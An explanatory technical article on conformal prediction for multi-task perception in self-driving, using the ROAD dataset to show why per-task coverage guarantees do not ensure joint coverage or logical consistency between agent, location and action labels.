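# Conformal prediction for perception systems: what coverage guarantees say, and do not say, about several related outputs

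## Perception systems with several outputs, and the terms used to judge them

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a trained model's single answer with a set of candidate answers. The user picks an error rate, such as 10%, and the method sizes the sets so that they miss the true answer no more often than that on average. It requires no knowledge of the model's inner workings, and the guarantee holds for a finite amount of data.

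A perception system is the part of a robot or vehicle that turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings. It often has to perform several *tasks*, each of which answers a different question about the same object. A self-driving car near a junction, for example, needs to know what the object ahead is, where on the road it is and what it is doing. Conformal prediction can supply a set of labels with a coverage guarantee for each task, but the guarantee does not ensure that the sets are consistent with each other. An object's agent set may contain only "traffic light" while its action set contains only "turning left".

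### One network, several heads

In a common design, one shared network, the backbone, converts the image's pixels into numerical features. Smaller networks called heads take those features, and each head produces the scores for one task. The heads use the same features, but unless a designer links them, each label depends only on its own head's scores.

The running example here is *ROAD* (Singh, Akrigg and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of 22 videos filmed from a car driving around Oxford, most of them a little over eight minutes long. It has 122,000 annotated frames, with about 560,000 boxes around traffic lights and "active" road users, a term that excludes parked cars. Each box has an agent label (pedestrian, car, bus), one or more action labels (braking, turning right) and usually one or more location labels, which describe the position as seen from the recording car (incoming lane, left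 pavement).

The lists contain 11 agent classes, 15 locations and 23 actions. Other counts differ mostly in what they include. Singh and colleagues elsewhere count 12 agents and 30 actions, which seems to add the recording car and its seven manoeuvres. They also say that one agent class, "small vehicle", never occurs in the data and that only 19 of the 23 actions occur. Later work on ROAD often uses 41 labels (10 agents, 12 locations and 19 actions).

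Singh and colleagues built the detector 3D-RetinaNet for ROAD with a shared backbone and a single list of scores instead of a separate head for each task. They trained each score as a separate yes-or-no prediction because a box can carry several labels. For *AR-CP*, a driver-assistance project, Doula, Mühlhäuser and Sanchez Guinea changed this design to give each task its own head with softmax scores, the arrangement most of the theory is written for.

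A softmax head is designed for tasks with exactly one correct label, but ROAD has about 640,000 action labels on its 560,000 boxes, an average of 1.14 per box, and its traffic lights have no location label. Anyone who calibrates three heads on ROAD must decide what counts as the true action of a car that is indicating right while turning right, and any coverage figure depends on that decision.

ROAD is also small for testing purposes. *ROAD-Waymo* (2024) presents a larger dataset with the same three kinds of label on American driving footage, and describes ROAD as lacking "both scale and true diversity".

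### Why a score is a poor probability

A softmax head computes a raw number z_k for every label k and converts these numbers into scores:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The scores are positive and add up to one, so they look like probabilities, but the formula doesn't guarantee that they match how often the model is right. A model is *calibrated* if its scores do match, so that labels with a score of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. Doula and colleagues point out that deep networks tend to be overconfident, meaning that their scores are higher than their accuracy. They worry most about rain, fog and darkness, where the sensor data are already poor. Objects outside the list of classes are a further problem, because the scores for the 11 agent classes still add up to one when the object is a horse.

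Poorly calibrated confidence scores cause problems for the systems that use them. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments* (2025) describes this problem in robot mapping, where uncertainty measures often come from fusing the uncalibrated confidence scores of perception systems. Cecílio, Friedrich and colleagues, who work on scene segmentation (labelling every region of an image), likewise argue that the safety of perception modules depends on well-calibrated uncertainty estimates.

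Suppose that at night the agent head gives "car" 0.46 and "medium vehicle", ROAD's class for vans, 0.41. A system that reports only the top label outputs "car" and omits the near-tie, which the set {car, medium vehicle} preserves. Whether the object is a car or a van hardly matters for a decision to brake. If the set were {car, pedestrian}, the ambiguity would matter a great deal, and a planner that received only "car" could not account for it. Doula and colleagues use such sets to inform human drivers. When a set is large, they display the nearest category that includes all its members, such as "vehicle".

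Conformal prediction is an alternative to repairing the scores. It uses them only to rank candidate labels, and it takes the cut-off from labelled examples. Poor scores then lead to large sets. A set with all 11 agent labels always contains the true label but is useless, so researchers judge a method on the size of its sets as well as on how often they contain the true label.

### Where the method came from

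Conformal prediction began at Royal Holloway, University of London. In *Learning by Transduction*, Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (1998) modified the support-vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, so that each prediction came with a measure of the evidence for it. They assumed that the examples were independent draws from one continuous probability distribution. In *Transduction with Confidence and Credibility*, Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk (1999) followed the same general idea with a new algorithm. It gave each classification a confidence value and a "credibility" value, which indicated how reliable the data behind it were. Both methods were *transductive*. *Transductive Confidence Machines for Pattern Recognition* explains that a transductive algorithm goes back to the whole training set for every new example and infers a rule for that example only. This repeats all the computation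 each time, which rules the approach out for a large network in a moving car.

In 2002, *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression*, by Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues, removed the need to retrain the prediction rule for each new input. The method splits the labelled data into a proper training set and a *calibration set*; for one collection of house prices, these held 382 and 99 examples. The rule is fitted once, on the training set, and its error is measured on each calibration example. For a new house, the method includes every price whose error would not be unusually large compared with those errors. The result is a "predictive region" instead of what the paper calls a bare prediction. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledged some loss in the quality of the confidence values, but considered it small relative to the gain in speed. The method is now called split conformal prediction,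 and it suits neural networks because it avoids repeated retraining.

### Coverage of one task and of all tasks

X denotes an input, such as one box in one frame, and Y_t denotes its true label on task t. The *prediction set* C_t(X) is the set of labels that the conformal method returns for that task. The method gives each candidate label a *nonconformity score*, which is higher when the label fits the model's output less well. A simple choice is one minus the softmax score. The method keeps the labels whose nonconformity scores do not exceed a threshold, which it sets from the scores of the true labels in the calibration set. The *miscoverage level*, α, is the error rate the user will tolerate.

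*Marginal coverage* is the probability that the set contains the true label, and the conformal guarantee for one task puts a floor under it:

P(Y_t ∈ C_t(X)) ≥ 1 − α

Marginal coverage is a probability averaged over inputs and over the calibration sets one might have drawn. If four fifths of the boxes come from daytime, 95% coverage by day and 70% by night average to 90%, which satisfies a 90% guarantee. *Conditional coverage* is stronger, because it requires the rate to hold for each input, or at least for each named group of inputs, such as night-time boxes.

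The guarantee also requires *exchangeability*, meaning that the calibration and test examples are equally likely in any order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this, but it is harder to satisfy with consecutive video frames. ROAD runs at 12 frames per second, and Singh and colleagues linked its boxes over time into about 7,000 tracks of some 80 boxes each, so many of the 560,000 boxes are near-copies of their neighbours. Shuffling the boxes before the split makes them exchangeable, but the guarantee then applies only to other boxes from the same 22 videos, not to boxes from a new street.

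*Joint coverage* is the probability that all the sets are right at once:

P(Y_1 ∈ C_1(X) and … and Y_T ∈ C_T(X))

If three tasks each miss the truth on 10% of boxes, joint coverage is 90% when the misses always fall on the same boxes and 70% when no two fall on the same box. The three marginal coverage figures are identical in both cases, so they are not enough to determine the risk for a planner that relies on agent, location and action together.

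### What a rule is

*Rules* state which combinations of labels across tasks are allowed, as a list or as a logical formula. For ROAD, *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) provides 243 constraints over the 41 labels. Each has the form "at least one of these holds". For example, {not red light, not green light} means that a traffic light cannot be red and green at the same time. Of the 243 constraints, 214 are exclusions of this kind between two labels. Others tie an action to the agents that can perform it, as in "if something is crossing, then it is a pedestrian or a cyclist". *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives another that spans two tasks, which is that a traffic light cannot turn left. The 41 yes-or-no labels allow about 2.2 trillion possible predictions, of which 4,985,868 satisfy all the constraints.

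For conformal prediction, how Giunchiglia and colleagues chose the constraints matters more than how many they chose. They wrote candidates by hand, removed those that followed from others, and kept only those that every annotated box in the dataset satisfied. They excluded "Pedestrians should cross at crossings" because real pedestrians cross elsewhere. They also excluded "it is not possible to both move towards and move away", which seems logically true, because annotation errors gave some boxes both labels. This filter makes sense because, if a box's true labels can break a rule, a system that discards forbidden combinations will sometimes discard the true one. But for a rule about who may do what, passing the filter shows only that the rule held in 22 Oxford videos, not that it holds everywhere.

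A list of combinations that have occurred is riskier still. Singh and colleagues defined classes for only 39 of the 152 theoretically possible agent-action pairs, because only those appeared in every training, validation and test portion. That is a sensible way to choose classes for a detector, but if the list were used as a rule for which outputs are allowed, it would exclude pairs that are merely rare.

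### Three meanings of "the outputs agree"

Doula, Güdelhöfer and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Semantically-Aware Autonomous Perception in Urban Environments*, observe that conformal methods do not typically address the consistency of labels across tasks. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, a survey of automated driving, make the stronger claim that standard conformal prediction does not address it. "Consistent" can mean several things when the outputs are sets.

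Take two tasks, agent and action, and allow exactly two combinations: pedestrian with crossing, and car with turning. (The real rules are looser. Cyclists turn too.) The *product set* consists of every combination that takes one label from each task's prediction set. With that, the three meanings are:

- *No contradiction*: at least one combination in the product set is allowed.
- *Every label supported*: each label in each prediction set belongs to at least one allowed combination in the product set.
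- *Full consistency*: every combination in the product set is allowed.

| Agent set | Action set | Allowed combinations | No contradiction | Every label supported | Full consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {pedestrian} | {turning} | 0 of 1 | no | no | no |
| {pedestrian, car} | {crossing} | 1 of 2 | yes | no | no |
| {pedestrian, car} | {crossing, turning} | 2 of 4 | yes | yes | no |
| {pedestrian} | {crossing} | 1 of 1 | yes | yes | yes |

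*Pruning* removes unsupported labels, which are those the rules don't allow with any label in the other set. If the sets are {pedestrian, car} and {crossing}, pruning removes "car" and leaves a fully consistent pair of sets. If the sets are {pedestrian, car} and {crossing, turning}, pruning removes nothing, because the rules allow "pedestrian" with "crossing" and "car" with "turning". Yet they forbid the other two combinations, pedestrian with turning and car with crossing. A planner that picks one label from each set without checking the rules can pick either forbidden combination.

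The system can resolve this by dropping one of the allowed pairs or by outputting both as a list of combinations. Dropping a pair makes the sets fully consistent, but they miss the truth whenever the dropped pair was the correct one. The list contains strictly more information than the two sets, because no agent set and action set have exactly those two pairs as their product.

If no prediction set is empty, full consistency implies that every label is supported, and support for every label rules out a contradiction. These implications can fail when a set is empty, which some conformal methods allow. If the agent set is empty, there are no combinations, so none is forbidden and none is allowed, and the output counts as both fully consistent and contradictory. Anyone measuring agreement has to specify how they treat that case and which meaning of agreement they use. For example, the third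 row of the table scores 100% if one counts supported labels and 50% if one counts allowed combinations.

None of the three meanings of "consistent" depends on whether the output is correct. If a pedestrian is crossing the road and the system returns {car} and {turning}, the output is fully consistent but wrong on both tasks.

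## The proof that a prediction set covers the true label

For a single task, the coverage guarantee follows from a short counting argument. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives the standard procedure, split conformal prediction, in a few lines.

### The procedure

Take the agent head of a road-scene detector and a calibration set of n labelled boxes. The developers choose α, and then:

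1. They compute the nonconformity score of the true label on each of the n boxes. If the score is one minus softmax, a pedestrian to whom the head gives 0.8 scores 0.2.
2. They sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the k-th as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
3. For a new box, the system scores every candidate label and keeps each one whose score is no higher than the threshold.

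With α = 0.1 and n = 19, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the set for a new box contains every label with a softmax score of at least 0.3.

With n = 8 boxes and 90% coverage, the threshold would be the ninth-smallest score, because 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 rounds up to 9. There are only eight scores, so the convention is to set the threshold to infinity, which makes every prediction set contain every label. A finite threshold requires at least 9 boxes for 90% coverage and 99 for 99%.

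The "+ 1" matters most when n is small. With ten boxes, the formula gives k = 10, so the threshold is the tenth smallest score. The ninth smallest would cover a new box only 9 times in 11, or 82% of the time, even though nine of the ten boxes have scores at or below it.

### The rank argument

The calibration scores are S_1, …, S_n, and S_(n+1) is the score of the new box's true label. Nobody knows that label when the system runs, but its score can still appear in the proof. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when S_(n+1) is at or below the threshold.

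The training data alone fixed the score function, so if the n + 1 boxes are exchangeable, their scores are too. Suppose first that no two scores are equal. The new score is then equally likely to be the smallest of the n + 1, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. It lies at or below the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when it ranks k-th or lower among all n + 1, because at most k − 1 calibration scores can then lie below it. There are k such ranks out of n + 1:

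P(Y ∈ C(X)) = k / (n + 1) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1)

Rounding up can only raise this above 1 − α, and by less than 1/(n + 1). When there are no ties, coverage therefore has a floor and a ceiling:

1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

For n = 19 the coverage is exactly 18/20, or 90%, and for n = 10 it is 10/11, or 90.9%.

Ties don't change the lower bound on coverage, but they can raise the upper bound by as much as the probability that the new score equals one of the calibration scores. In the extreme case, a head gives all 11 agent labels the same softmax score on every box. Every score then ties, so every prediction set contains all 11 labels and coverage is 100%.

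*Knowing what you know* (Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi, 2020) calls this argument "beautifully simple" and gives it in two lines. The argument doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, so a head that assigned scores at random would also reach 90%, with sets that held about 10 of the 11 labels on average. The ceiling ensures only that the sets are no larger than the score function needs to reach the target, so it puts no fixed limit on their size.

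The proof requires developers to fix the score before they use the calibration data. If they calibrate on boxes that they also used for training, the model will fit those boxes better than new ones, and the threshold will be too low. One of the textbook's exercises describes a subtler mistake, in which someone picks whichever of two trained models has the lower error on the calibration set, then sets the threshold on the same data. The guarantee no longer holds, because the choice of score depended on the calibration boxes but not on the new box. Tuning a score's settings on the calibration set causes the same problem, and using another held-out set for selection and tuning avoids it. The proof also requires exchangeability, which may not hold for video or in bad weather.

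The argument also assumes that each box has one true label, but a box in ROAD can have several true actions. One fix is to score each calibration box by its worst-fitting true action. The rank argument then applies unchanged, and the resulting set contains all of a box's true actions at least 90% of the time. For such problems, Cauchois and colleagues return an inner set that should contain only true labels and an outer set that should contain every true label. They guarantee that both conditions hold together with probability at least 1 − α. They avoid listing whole combinations of labels, because 19 yes-or-no actions already allow more than half a million.

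### Coverage from one calibration set

The 90% coverage is an average over calibration sets, but a vehicle uses a threshold computed from only one. The long-run coverage with that threshold may be somewhat above or below 90%.

If the boxes are independent draws from one distribution, the spread has an exact formula. Replace each score by its percentile among all the true-label scores that the detector would produce in the long run. Without ties, these percentiles are uniform between 0 and 1, and the coverage of a threshold is simply the threshold's own percentile. The k-th smallest of n uniform numbers follows a Beta distribution:

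coverage for a fixed calibration set ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

When (n + 1)(1 − α) is a whole number, long-run coverage has mean 1 − α and variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2). For α = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 6.5 percentage points with 19 calibration boxes, 3 points with 100 and 0.95 points with 1,000. So a developer with 1,000 calibration boxes can expect long-run coverage between about 88% and 92%, with roughly a 5% chance that it falls outside that range.

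A developer who wants more than a good average can ask for a limit on bad luck. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set, the long-run error rate is no higher than

α + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this gives 13.9%. Vovk describes the bound as simple but somewhat crude, and his exact version, which uses the binomial distribution, gives just under 12%. To be 95% sure that the error rate is at most 10%, the developer can run the same procedure with α set to about 8.5%.

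These figures hold only if the boxes are independent, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability. If a thousand ROAD boxes came from whole tracks of about 80 boxes each, they would show only a dozen or so objects, and the true spread could be closer to that of a dozen examples than a thousand.

Guarantees against an unlucky data set also require separate training and calibration data. The older transductive form, which refits the model for each candidate label, has the same average guarantee but no general protection against an unlucky data set. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score function for which, with probability close to α, the training data lead to sets that miss every future label. The function is deliberately contrived, and they expect ordinary scores to behave better.

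### Three scores for classification

Any score function that the developers fix in advance gives valid coverage. The choice of function affects how large the sets are and which inputs get the large ones, and the textbook calls this choice "the single most important decision" in applying the method. For a numerical task, such as estimating the distance to an object, the score can be the absolute error of the prediction, which gives an interval of constant width. Three scores are common for classification.

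With the score used in the steps above, one minus softmax, the prediction set contains every label whose softmax score reaches a fixed cut-off. The textbook uses the negative of the softmax score, which differs only by a constant and gives the same sets.

*APS* (adaptive prediction sets) ranks the labels from most to least probable. A label's score is its own softmax score plus those of all the labels ranked above it. If the ranking starts with car at 0.46 and medium vehicle at 0.41, "car" scores 0.46 and "medium vehicle" scores 0.87. The set therefore grows until its labels' total probability reaches a certain amount.

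*RAPS*, the regularised version, adds a penalty to the APS score of labels far down the ranking:

RAPS score = APS score + λ · max(0, rank − r)

The developers choose λ and r. The penalty discourages large sets, which APS tends to produce when a model spreads small scores over many unlikely labels.

An invented example shows the differences. Suppose there are four classes and the softmax scores are exactly right. By day, which accounts for four fifths of the boxes, they are 0.96, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. By night they are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a very large calibration set, α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and r = 1, the three scores give:

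| Score | Threshold | Labels per set, day / night | Coverage, day / night | Average coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus softmax | 0.70 | 1 / 2 | 96% / 70% | 90.8% | 1.2 |
| APS | 0.96 | 1 / 3 | 96% / 90% | 94.8% | 1.4 |
| RAPS | 0.96 | 1 / 2 | 96% / 70% | 90.8% | 1.2 |

All three scores satisfy the 90% guarantee. One minus softmax produces small sets, but its night-time coverage falls to 70%. APS includes an extra label at night, which raises coverage there to 90%. In this example, the RAPS penalty removes that label again, though a smaller λ would have kept it.

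APS exceeds the target coverage because the example has so few distinct scores that ties are common. The original form of APS avoids this by counting only a random fraction of the label's own softmax score. Coverage is then exactly 90% by day and by night, but about 6% of the daytime sets are empty. A developer can avoid empty sets by adding the top-ranked label to them, since adding labels never lowers coverage.

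Romano and colleagues introduced APS, and Cauchois and colleagues describe its sets as having conditional coverage when the model is well specified. The model in the example is well specified by construction. A real network generally won't be well specified for night scenes, and then only the average coverage guarantee holds.

### Why no method can promise coverage for every input

Cauchois and colleagues consider the 96%/70% pattern typical of standard conformal classification, which covers easy examples well and misses more of the hard ones.

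No method can remedy this by guaranteeing 90% coverage for each possible input, for every data distribution, without returning sets that are close to useless. Vovk proved a form of this result for classification by adapting a lemma by Lei and Wasserman. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a proof that makes a small change to the data distribution.

Suppose a method guaranteed 90% coverage for each input, whatever the distribution. We can choose one exact image x and any label, say "bus", and change the real distribution only so that, once in a million boxes, the camera returns exactly x and the object is a bus. Image x practically never occurs in the real distribution, so in the altered one it nearly always shows a bus. To meet the guarantee there, the method must include "bus" in its set for x at least 90% of the time.

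But a data set of 1,000 boxes from the altered world has at least a 99.9% chance of containing none of the added images, in which case it is indistinguishable from real-world data. The method must therefore behave almost identically in the real world, and include "bus" for image x at least 89.9% of the time. Making the added images rarer brings this bound as close to 90% as we like.

The choice of "bus" was arbitrary, so the same holds for all 11 agent labels, and the average set for x must contain at least 9.9 of them. A system could do as well without looking at the image by returning all 11 labels 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise. If the answer is a number instead of a class, the interval must be infinitely long at least 90% of the time.

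Formally, the theorem applies to inputs whose individual values each have probability zero. There are only finitely many digital images, but this makes little difference, because the argument needs only an image that is far rarer than the alteration and an alteration that is far rarer than one in n. A method that provides the promised coverage for every distribution must return uninformative sets even when the real data are simple.

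Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani (2021) examined how far one must weaken the requirement. One option is to require 90% coverage on every group that makes up at least a tenth of the inputs, without naming the groups in advance. Ordinary conformal prediction can meet this if it runs at 99% coverage, because when only 1% of all boxes are misses, no group containing at least a tenth of the boxes can have a miss rate above 10%. This makes the sets larger everywhere, including on inputs that already had adequate coverage. For numerical answers, the textbook proves a lower bound on interval length, which implies that no method can give much shorter intervals than this one.

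### Separate thresholds for classes and groups

Coverage is much easier to guarantee for groups that the developers name in advance, provided that each group has a positive probability of occurring. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) points out that this condition has far-reaching consequences. It allows a group such as night-time boxes, which recur in the calibration data, but rules out a single image, which does not. The groups must be named first because "the boxes on which the set is wrong" is also a group, and its coverage is zero by definition.

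For groups that depend on the input, such as day and night, the developers sort the calibration boxes by group and compute a threshold for each group. The boxes within a group are still exchangeable, so the rank argument applies to each group separately.

Classes need one more step, because the system doesn't know the class of a new box. To decide whether "pedestrian" belongs in the set, it compares the pedestrian score with the scores of calibration boxes that really were pedestrians. It does the same for each other label, with that label's own threshold. The guarantee becomes

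P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = y) ≥ 1 − α for every class y

Since each class has its own threshold, each can also have its own α. Vovk suggests this for spam filters, where losing a genuine email does more harm than letting spam through. A driving system could likewise accept a 1% miss rate for pedestrians and 10% for traffic lights.

Class-wise calibration needs more data because the relevant sample size is the number of calibration examples in each class, rather than the total n. A class with fewer than nine examples has no finite threshold at 90%, so its label goes into every set. Four of the 23 action classes in ROAD never occur in the data, so class-wise calibration on the full list would put all four in the action set of every box. The developers would have to drop those classes and give up any claim about them.

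Nine examples are enough to give a class a finite threshold, but not a dependable one, because the standard deviation of its coverage is 9 percentage points by the Beta formula. Reducing this to one point takes about 900 examples. If the class makes up 1% of all boxes, the developers need about 90,000 labelled boxes to find that many. Splitting every class again by day and night leaves even fewer examples of the rarest combinations.

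Other methods let the threshold vary more smoothly. Cauchois and colleagues use part of the data to learn how the true label's score varies with the input, then calibrate on a separate part. Their sets keep the average guarantee for any sample size. They achieve conditional coverage only in the limit of unlimited data, and only if the learned functions converge to the right ones. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists another approach, which requires coverage errors to average to zero when weighted by a chosen function of the input. If the function equals one at night and zero by day, this requirement becomes the night-time guarantee. Other functions can represent groups with gradual boundaries.

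Class-wise coverage measures how often the set includes "pedestrian" when the object is a pedestrian. A planner still needs the reverse, such as how often the object is a car when the set is {car}, because it has only the set to work from. Suppose a system with a 90% coverage target returns all the labels for 60% of boxes and a single label for the other 40%, and the single labels are right three quarters of the time. Average coverage is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 90%, which meets the target, but a quarter of the single-label sets are wrong.

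## What coverage of each task leaves open about agreement between tasks

Even if a detector meets a 90% coverage target on both the agent task and the action task, its outputs for the two tasks may contradict each other in a fifth of all scenes, or in none. Three hypothetical systems show this range.

### Three systems that meet the same target

The systems face the same 100 scenes, 50 with a pedestrian crossing and 50 with a car turning. The rules again allow exactly two combinations, pedestrian with crossing and car with turning. ROAD-R also forbids the other two pairs: one of its rules is that a car cannot be crossing, and others reserve turning for vehicles and cyclists. (It does let a car "cross from left", which is a separate label.)

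- System A returns one label per task. In 10 scenes it mistakes a crossing pedestrian for a turning car or the reverse, so both labels are wrong together.
- System B also returns one label per task. Its agent label is wrong in 10 scenes and its action label is wrong in 10 others.
- System C returns both labels for both tasks in every scene.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of agent / action | 90% / 90% | 90% / 90% | 100% / 100% |
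| Scenes where both sets contain the truth | 90 | 80 | 100 |
| Contradictory scenes | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Fully consistent scenes | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| Forbidden combinations | 0 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 200 of 400 |

Ordinary calibration can produce all three systems. Suppose each head always gives its top label a softmax probability of 0.8 and the other label 0.2, and the developers calibrate on 99 scenes, using one minus the softmax probability as the score. If the top label is right in 90 scenes, the true label's score is 0.2 in those scenes and 0.8 in the other nine. The threshold is the 90th smallest score, 0.2, so every set contains only the top label, as in systems A and B. If the top label is wrong in one more calibration scene, the threshold rises to 0.8 and every set contains both labels, as in system C.

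System B shows that coverage does not imply agreement, and system C shows that even 100% coverage does not prevent forbidden combinations. System A shows that outputs can agree and still be wrong. A monitor that raised an alarm at every contradiction would catch none of system A's faulty scenes. It would catch all 20 of system B's, but it couldn't tell which of the two labels was wrong.

### How much agreement is worth as evidence

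*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes the same asymmetry for two experts who take the same test. If they disagree, they cannot both be entirely right, but if they agree completely, any result is still possible, including that both are entirely wrong. The same reasoning applies to experts who answer different questions when a rule links their answers. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of one classifier that labels a noun phrase a city and another that labels it an animal. Nothing is both, so at least one classifier is wrong.

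Agreement can still be evidence of correctness. Platanios and colleagues also assumed that classifiers that agree are more likely to be correct, and on four real data sets they estimated accuracy to within a few percentage points of the true values without any labelled examples. Without rules relating the categories, the same agreement would appear if all the right and wrong answers were swapped, so they had to assume further that most classifiers do better than chance.

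Rules do not always remove the ambiguity. In the pedestrian/car example, swapping pedestrian with car and crossing with turning changes each allowed pair into the other, so a system that was wrong on both tasks in all 100 scenes would still satisfy the rules.

Agreement is also weaker evidence when the classifiers tend to fail together. A blurred image that misleads one head may well mislead another on the same backbone, so system A's pattern of errors is a realistic concern.

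A model with the rules built in can still give outputs that are consistent but wrong. DeepProbLog, a system that combines a neural network with logical rules, can read two handwritten digits and add them to get their sum, so the digits and the sum always match. If its training examples give only the sums, it may learn to read a 3 as a 2 and a 4 as a 5, since both pairs add up to 7. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of DeepProbLog on a data set designed to provoke such errors, where its output was always consistent but its digits were right only 13% of the time.

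### Why calibration does not link the tasks

The calibration scores form a table with one row per scene and one column per task. Each task's threshold is computed only from its own column, so it does not reflect which tasks fit badly in the same scene.

Shuffling the action column while leaving the agent column in place wouldn't change either threshold, but it could change how often both tasks miss together, which is the difference between systems A and B. The calculation doesn't use the rules either, so the system would return the same prediction sets if the developers replaced every rule with its opposite.

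Bortolotti and colleagues calibrate individual labels in this way, and they list consistency and coverage as separate requirements. Any agreement between separately calibrated sets has to come from the model. A network trained on labels that obey the rules may learn some of the connection between tasks, and two heads that were always right would always agree. Short of perfect accuracy, a more accurate model can still break the rules more often than a less accurate one, as Giunchiglia and colleagues found when they compared six detectors on ROAD-R.

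### The range of joint coverage

Per-task coverage does put limits on joint coverage. Let m_t be the miss rate of task t. Some task misses at least as often as the worst single task does, and at most as often as all the miss rates added together (the *union bound*). Joint coverage therefore satisfies

1 − (m_1 + … + m_T) ≤ joint coverage ≤ 1 − max(m_1, …, m_T)

If three tasks each have exactly 90% coverage, their joint coverage can be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9. If the misses are independent, it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729.

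Conformal prediction alone guarantees only the lower figure, because sets that cover more than 90% can raise joint coverage above 0.9, as in system C. The union bound does not require the tasks to be independent, and it holds whether or not they share a calibration set.

As tasks are added, the guaranteed minimum for joint coverage soon becomes too low to be useful. Ten tasks can each have 90% coverage without all ten being right in any scene, because a different task can miss in each one. Joint coverage would be about 35% if the misses were independent and 90% if they always coincided.

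Messoudi, Destercke and Rousseau (2021), in *Copula-Based Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression*, studied the same problem for systems that predict several numbers at once. They note that an earlier weather-forecasting study had essentially checked coverage for each quantity separately. They use a copula, a function that describes how random quantities depend on one another. The copula of the tasks' scores gives the joint coverage from the coverage of each task. The values 0.7, 0.729 and 0.9 come from the standard copula formulas for the lower bound, independence and the upper bound, respectively. The copula is usually unknown, so Messoudi and colleagues estimate it from the rows of the calibration table, which is one of several ways to target joint coverage directly.

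Without such an estimate, multiplying the coverage rates gives only a guess at joint coverage. Suppose three tasks each have the coverage from the earlier example, 96% by day and 70% by night, with an average of 90.8%. Multiplying the averages gives a joint coverage of 75%. If the misses are independent within the day and within the night, the true figure is 78%, which is higher because night scenes are harder for all three tasks. At night, though, all three sets contain the truth only 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

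### A limit on contradictions

If the true labels always obey the rules, coverage also limits how often the sets can contradict each other. The argument has three steps:

1. Suppose every prediction set contains its task's true label. The true combination is then in the product set.
2. The rules allow that combination, so the product set contains at least one allowed combination and there is no contradiction.
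3. A contradiction therefore proves that at least one set missed its true label.

Adding the union bound gives

P(contradiction) ≤ P(at least one set misses) ≤ α_1 + … + α_T

For two tasks with 90% coverage each, contradictions occur in at most 20% of scenes on average. System B reaches exactly 20%, so per-task coverage alone can't give a tighter general bound. For three tasks the limit is 30%, and a method that guaranteed 90% joint coverage would lower it to 10%. These limits still hold when a prediction set is empty, because an empty set causes a contradiction but also counts as a miss.

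The condition on the rules is easy to overlook. ROAD-R includes the rule that a cyclist cannot brake. Real cyclists do, but no annotated box in the 22 videos combines the two labels, perhaps because the definition of braking mentions lit brake lights. If an annotator marked a slowing cyclist as braking and the system returned {cyclist} and {braking}, both sets would be right and the rules would still report a contradiction. If the true labels break the rules in a fraction ρ of scenes, the limit becomes

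P(contradiction) ≤ α_1 + … + α_T + ρ

Developers can also use the bound in reverse, on data without labels. Suppose that two tasks each have a 90% coverage target and that their prediction sets contradict each other in 35% of several thousand new scenes. If the rules hold, at least one set has missed the true answer in each of those scenes, so at least one task must have a miss rate of 17.5% or more. With a large calibration set and largely independent scenes, chance is unlikely to explain a rate so far above 10%. More likely, the scenes differ from the calibration data or the rules don't fit them.

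Corrada-Emmanuel builds alarms on a similar principle, using only counts of the answers. In one example, two graders compared 25 pairs of chatbot responses and gave one of three verdicts on each pair. The counts of each grader's verdicts were enough to show that, whatever the correct verdicts were, at least one grader was right no more than about 46% of the time on at least one verdict.

A low contradiction rate is not as reassuring. Systems A and C both have a rate of zero, but system A is wrong on both tasks in a tenth of its scenes.

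### Why more coverage does not remove forbidden combinations

The bound applies to contradictions, where every combination in the product set is forbidden. It does not limit how often the set contains both forbidden and allowed combinations. In system C, the set contains both in every scene, at 100% coverage.

Requiring higher coverage cannot restore full consistency between tasks. Lowering α raises each threshold or leaves it unchanged, so the prediction sets can gain labels but never lose any. Every forbidden combination in the product set therefore remains, and new ones may appear. Higher coverage can still remove a contradiction if an added label creates an allowed combination.

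Adding a label to one task's set can give a label in the other set a partner, or it can introduce a label without one. If the sets are {pedestrian, car} and {crossing}, adding "turning" to the second set gives "car" a partner. If they are {pedestrian} and {crossing}, adding "car" to the first set introduces a label without a partner. Pruning would remove such a label, but it would leave system C's sets unchanged.

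### What a product set cannot express

System C's difficulty comes partly from the form of its output. An agent set and an action set cannot represent only "a pedestrian crossing or a car turning", because their product also contains the two forbidden pairs, a pedestrian turning and a car crossing. In general, any product set that contains (a, b) and (a′, b′) also contains (a, b′) and (a′, b), which are two additional pairs when a ≠ a′ and b ≠ b′.

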